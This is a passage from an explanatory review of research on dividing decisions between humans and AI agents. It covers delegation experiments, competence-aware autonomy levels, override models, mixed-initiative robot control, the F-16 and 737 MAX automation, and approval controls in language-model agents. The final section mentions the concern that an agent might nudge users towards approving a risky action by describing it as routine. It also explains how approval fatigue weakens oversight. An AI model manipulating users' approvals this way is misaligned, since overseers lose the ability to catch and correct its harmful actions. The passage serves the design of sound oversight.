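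The designer may also have a different goal. A company that earns money from each use might want people to delegate as often as possible. Greenwood and colleagues show that the pair can perform arbitrarily worse with a machine designed for this goal than with the best delegate.

All these results assume that the human knows, for each of her categories, whether she or the machine does better. The paper suggests that she could learn this from experience or from other users. Experiments suggest that people often don't know it.

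### How well people delegate

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared people who could delegate classification tasks to an AI with an AI that could delegate them to people. The AI alone outperformed people on these tasks. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to people, but not when people chose which cases to pass to the AI.

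Fügener and colleagues conclude that people kept the wrong cases because they could not assess their own abilities correctly. Participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy when the researchers gave them one, so a 2019 working paper on the same research, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, rejects the explanation that they simply didn't like relying on a machine. The researchers consider poor self-assessment a more basic limit than reluctance to use AI, because people are not aware of it.

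The AI gained even from working with people who did badly at the task. To see how this is possible, suppose an AI classifies 100 images. It is confident about 80 and gets 76 of those right, and it is unsure about the other 20 and gets 6 right, for a total of 82. A person gets 60 per cent right in both groups. If the AI passes her the 20 images it is unsure about, she gets 12 right and the total rises to 88. If she instead chooses which images to take, but can't tell which ones she is good at, she might take 20 at random. She again gets 12 right, but the AI gets only about 66 of the remaining 80 right, so the total falls to about 78.

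This is good evidence against leaving the decision to an untrained person. It supports leaving the decision to the agent only if the agent is less confident where it is likely to be wrong, which may not be true in its blind spots.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

Training might give people the knowledge they lack. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds an AI's weak areas and teaches people about them. In the experiments, people saw the AI's answer as advice and could accept it by pressing a button, although accepting an answer unchecked is much like delegating.

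The method starts with records of when people relied on the AI and whether they and the AI were right. A program searches for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, and the program improves the description by giving the language model cases that don't fit the description. The result is a rule such as "ignore the AI on highways at night".

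Each lesson covers one rule. The participant answers an example and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the rule, how often people and the AI are right in such cases, and more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tested this on two tasks: saying whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an old language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

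| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI and on-screen recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points compared with untaught participants, a narrowly statistically significant result. Taught participants also did better than the AI alone, but the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Each condition had about 50 people, and each person saw only 20 photographs.

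The lessons did not help with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was much better than the people and explained its answers convincingly. A person who gets half the questions right has fewer opportunities to correct the AI. The traffic-light task suited the method better because the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

The on-screen recommendations told people whether to rely on the AI in each case. None produced a clear improvement, and they may have done harm on the exam questions. They also slowed people down. In the traffic-light task, people who had completed the lessons took 5.9 seconds per photograph without recommendations and 7.6 seconds with them.

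Teaching a person about a blind spot helps only if she can recognise the situations it covers. A driver who learns that the agent fails with ambulances can take over when she sees one. But if she learns that she overlooks cyclists, she still won't know when to hand over, because she won't notice the cyclist.

### When the agent learns how much it may decide

The competence-aware systems mentioned earlier learn when to act alone from a human's approvals and overrides. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* describes one with four levels of autonomy:

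- With no autonomy, a human performs the action.
- With verified autonomy, the agent asks for approval before it acts.
- With supervised autonomy, it acts while a human watches and can override it.
- With unsupervised autonomy, it acts alone.

The agent chooses an action and a level together. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a door. Having a human open it carries a penalty of 3, while asking her for approval carries a penalty of 1. If she refuses, she has to open the door herself, which adds 3. If she approves with probability $q$, asking has an expected penalty of $1+3(1-q)$. This is less than 3 when $q$ is above one third, so the robot should ask in that case. It estimates $q$ from her past answers.

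The robot also has to try new levels to find out whether they work, which could be dangerous. The researchers therefore require it to get a human's permission before it tries a level it is not yet allowed to use. They suggest stricter initial limits where failure would do more harm, such as near pedestrians.

In a simulation, a robot made deliveries across a campus with crosswalks and doors. On its first run, it asked for approval before 45.8 per cent of its actions. By its 150th run, it had stopped asking, and it took 87.5 per cent of actions alone and left the rest to a human. Learning this took about 275 pieces of human feedback, most of them in the early runs.

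In another simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. At first, it had to ask before moving into that lane. Once there, it could not safely wait for an answer, so it drove under supervision or gave the human control. After fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, it used the best level of autonomy in almost 90 per cent of situations. Asking before a dangerous manoeuvre is also useful in real tasks, because the agent often cannot stop to ask halfway through.

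The agent doesn't need to understand why a human refuses. Suppose the delivery robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and it can't tell the two kinds apart. If 60 per cent of doors are push doors, the human approves 60 per cent of requests, and the pattern looks random to the robot. Asking then has an expected cost of 2.2, so the robot keeps asking at every door instead of acting on its blind spot. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an advantage, because a robot can respect a human's judgement about dangers that its sensors miss, such as black ice. The system also uses the search for missing features described earlier, so it could eventually learn to treat the two kinds of door differently.

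The human's blind spots remain a problem. The researchers define the system's competence as the optimal level of autonomy given how the human responds, so it depends on what she believes as well as on what the machine can do. If she underestimates the machine, it will ask her too often. If she doesn't notice cyclists, she will approve manoeuvres that endanger them, and the car will learn that it can make those manoeuvres without supervision. It will then receive no feedback on them, so it would have no way to discover the mistake or to notice that the road had changed since it last asked.

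### When a separate program decides

The 2019 method leaves the decision to a program that predicts both parties' blind spots. Such a program can use information that neither party has and learn from thousands of drives, more than one person could remember. It also doesn't rely on people to follow its recommendations. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that if a program had automatically applied ten of their traffic-light rules to photographs it had not learned from, the pair would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. That is close to what people achieved after the lessons, though the two figures come from different tests.

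But choosing well between the human and the agent can't make up for a badly designed agent. Suppose a program in Greenwood and colleagues' example sees both the row and the column and picks whichever party will do better in each of the 16 situations. With the first machine, this would reduce the pair's average loss only from 54.5 to 48.75, because in many situations neither party's action is good. Redesigning the machine and leaving the decision to the human reduced the loss to 5.3.

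A separate program can also make mistakes that neither the human nor the agent expects. A driver who receives control may not know whether the program detected an ambulance or reacted to a shadow, and if it misses something and never offers her control, she gets no warning. A designer can reduce this risk by letting her override the program, but then she needs to know when to do so.

### Giving the human the power to override

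Banik and Hovakimyan show that the best hand-off policy changes with how likely the human is to intervene. Suppose the machine is in control, and the human would save an amount $D$ over the rest of the task if she had control instead. She can try to take over without the machine's agreement. This has a penalty of $h$ for her effort and succeeds with probability $p$. Alternatively, the two can agree on the transfer. This always succeeds but adds a penalty of $a$ for the machine's part in it. The expected gains are

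$$\text{override: } pD-h,\qquad \text{agreed transfer: } D-h-a$$

In the paper's drone test, $h$ is 0.3 and $a$ is 0.2. Suppose $p$ is 0.7. If human control would save 0.5, an override attempt gains 0.05 and an agreed transfer gains nothing, so the human should try to override. If it would save 1, an override attempt gains 0.4 and an agreed transfer gains 0.5, so the machine should cooperate. If it would save only 0.4, both options give a net loss, so the machine should keep control.

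An override attempt can be the best option only if

$$p\ \geq\ \frac{h}{h+a}$$

which is 0.6 in this test. If the human is less likely than this to get control, the pair should not rely on her to intervene, and any worthwhile transfer should be an agreed one. In practice, the machine would have to alert her. Banik and Hovakimyan also suggest making it easier for her to take over, which would lower $h$ and with it the threshold.

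The paper calls $p$ the human's "override propensity" and uses it to represent the combined effect of trust, workload and the importance of the moment. In the drone test, $p$ was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 near the end, and the policy was given these values in advance. The paper proposes estimating $p$ from past behaviour. If a human intervened at 12 of the 40 moments when she could have, the estimate is 0.3.

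That estimate needs careful interpretation because a human who rarely intervenes may be inattentive or may rarely have had a reason to intervene. The average can also hide her blind spots, since she might intervene reliably when the car drifts out of its lane but never when it gets too close to a cyclist. The researchers suggest that later versions could estimate the propensity separately for different situations. They have yet to compare any of this with how real operators behave.

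The human's higher rank in this model also limits how much the machine can help her. If she is in control and has overlooked a cyclist, she has no reason to agree to hand over control.

### When both can take control

In *mixed-initiative control*, the human and the machine have equal authority to take control. Each can correct the other, but they may also compete for control. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a simulated robot that searched a disaster site.

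An earlier control program compared the robot's speed with the speed a route planner would choose. If the robot was doing much worse than the planner, the program switched control to the other party. But operators sometimes slowed down to examine something. The program treated this as bad driving and took control, and the operator took it back. This exchange could happen several times in a row.

The new controller used two additional sources of information about the operator. A camera tracked the position of her head to estimate whether she was looking at the control screen, and another program used the robot's distance and angle from possible destinations to infer where she was heading. The controller applied its rules in order of importance. If she was looking away while she had control and the robot was moving, the machine took over. If she seemed to be exploring, it left her in control.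 If neither rule applied, it considered how well the robot was moving.

Thirteen people used both controllers while solving puzzles about rotated objects, which were meant to distract them. The table shows averages per run.

| | Earlier controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the researchers | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by the operators | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Changes of control | 28.15 | 16.38 |
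| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

Ten of the 13 operators had no collisions with the new controller, compared with five with the earlier one. Operators who crashed with the earlier controller said conflict was the main cause, which is plausible in narrow spaces where control keeps changing. Completion time and reported workload did not clearly differ between the two controllers.

The study was small, and the operators were not professionals. The controller also had information about the area in advance, which helped it recognise when someone was exploring. If an operator stopped to look at something the designers hadn't thought of, the machine might again take control from her. Still, the results show that a machine with the power to take control needs information about what the human is trying to do, not just about how well the task is going.

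### When the machine overrules a pilot

Machine takeovers in aviation have worked both well and badly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control. This can save a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented and so can't be expected to ask for help.

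The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene. By then, a pilot who knew about the danger would normally have pulled up already, so the system rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. Pilots can also override it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used one at a time and did not compare them. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor it was using gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had raised it, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

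Pilots could disconnect the motor that MCAS used, but they had to work out what was wrong while the aircraft was pulling towards the ground. Before the first crash, their manuals did not explain MCAS. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose seems too high, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots can't counteract it with the control column.

A machine should need stronger evidence to overrule a human than to ask her to take over, because a mistaken takeover can prevent her from correcting the error, while a mistaken request only wastes her time. The F-16 system acts only when the pilot has almost no time left to act. The original MCAS could act on one false reading, even while the pilots were resisting it.

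### Asking and interrupting with language-model agents

Language model agents combine several of these arrangements. The agent can ask, the user can interrupt, and a fixed rule can require approval for certain actions. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the controls in 22 agent systems from companies, researchers and open-source projects.

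A user can interrupt an agent, which pauses or stops it, or take over and do part of the work herself. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, let users take over the browser, and a research system called Cocoa let them take over individual steps in the agent's plan. Some products also had a "watch mode", in which the agent worked on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, only while the user supervised it.

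Interrupting an agent can be difficult because it may be halfway through an action. If the user stops it after it has moved 60 of 100 files to a new folder, it could leave the files split between the two folders, finish the move or put the 60 files back. Feng and colleagues say designers have to decide what should happen then. Any of these options might be right, so the agent should at least tell the user which one it chose.

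Users could also set rules for when the agent needs approval. In some systems, these rules override a setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. Such a rule works even when the agent doesn't notice that something is wrong. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a request may be confident that it should delete a folder, but a rule that requires approval for every deletion still applies.

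Asking a user to approve too many actions can make her approval meaningless. Suppose an agent asks before each of the 200 actions it takes in a day. Four are harmful, and the user spots a harmful action whenever she reads the request carefully. At 20 seconds each, reading all 200 requests would take over an hour. If she gets tired and reads only one in five, she catches an average of 0.8 harmful actions. If the agent asks only before the 20 actions that delete files, spend money or send messages, she can read every request in under seven minutes. If three of the four harmful actions are among them, she catches all three. The fourth looks like routine work, and she has to find it some other way.

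Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about watch mode. If it starts too often, it interrupts the work, and a user who is supposed to be watching may not be paying attention. They compare this with Tesla's driver-assistance system, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but could not ensure they were alert. They also warn that an agent might nudge users towards approval, for example by describing a risky action as routine.

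Their review describes which controls exist, but not how often people use them or whether they do so at the right moments. The study of professional designers described earlier counted how often users stopped the agent, but not how many mistakes they missed, so it can't show whether they stopped it too rarely or too often. A better test would plant errors in an agent's work, including some that users tend to overlook, and measure how often the agent asks about them and how often the user steps in.
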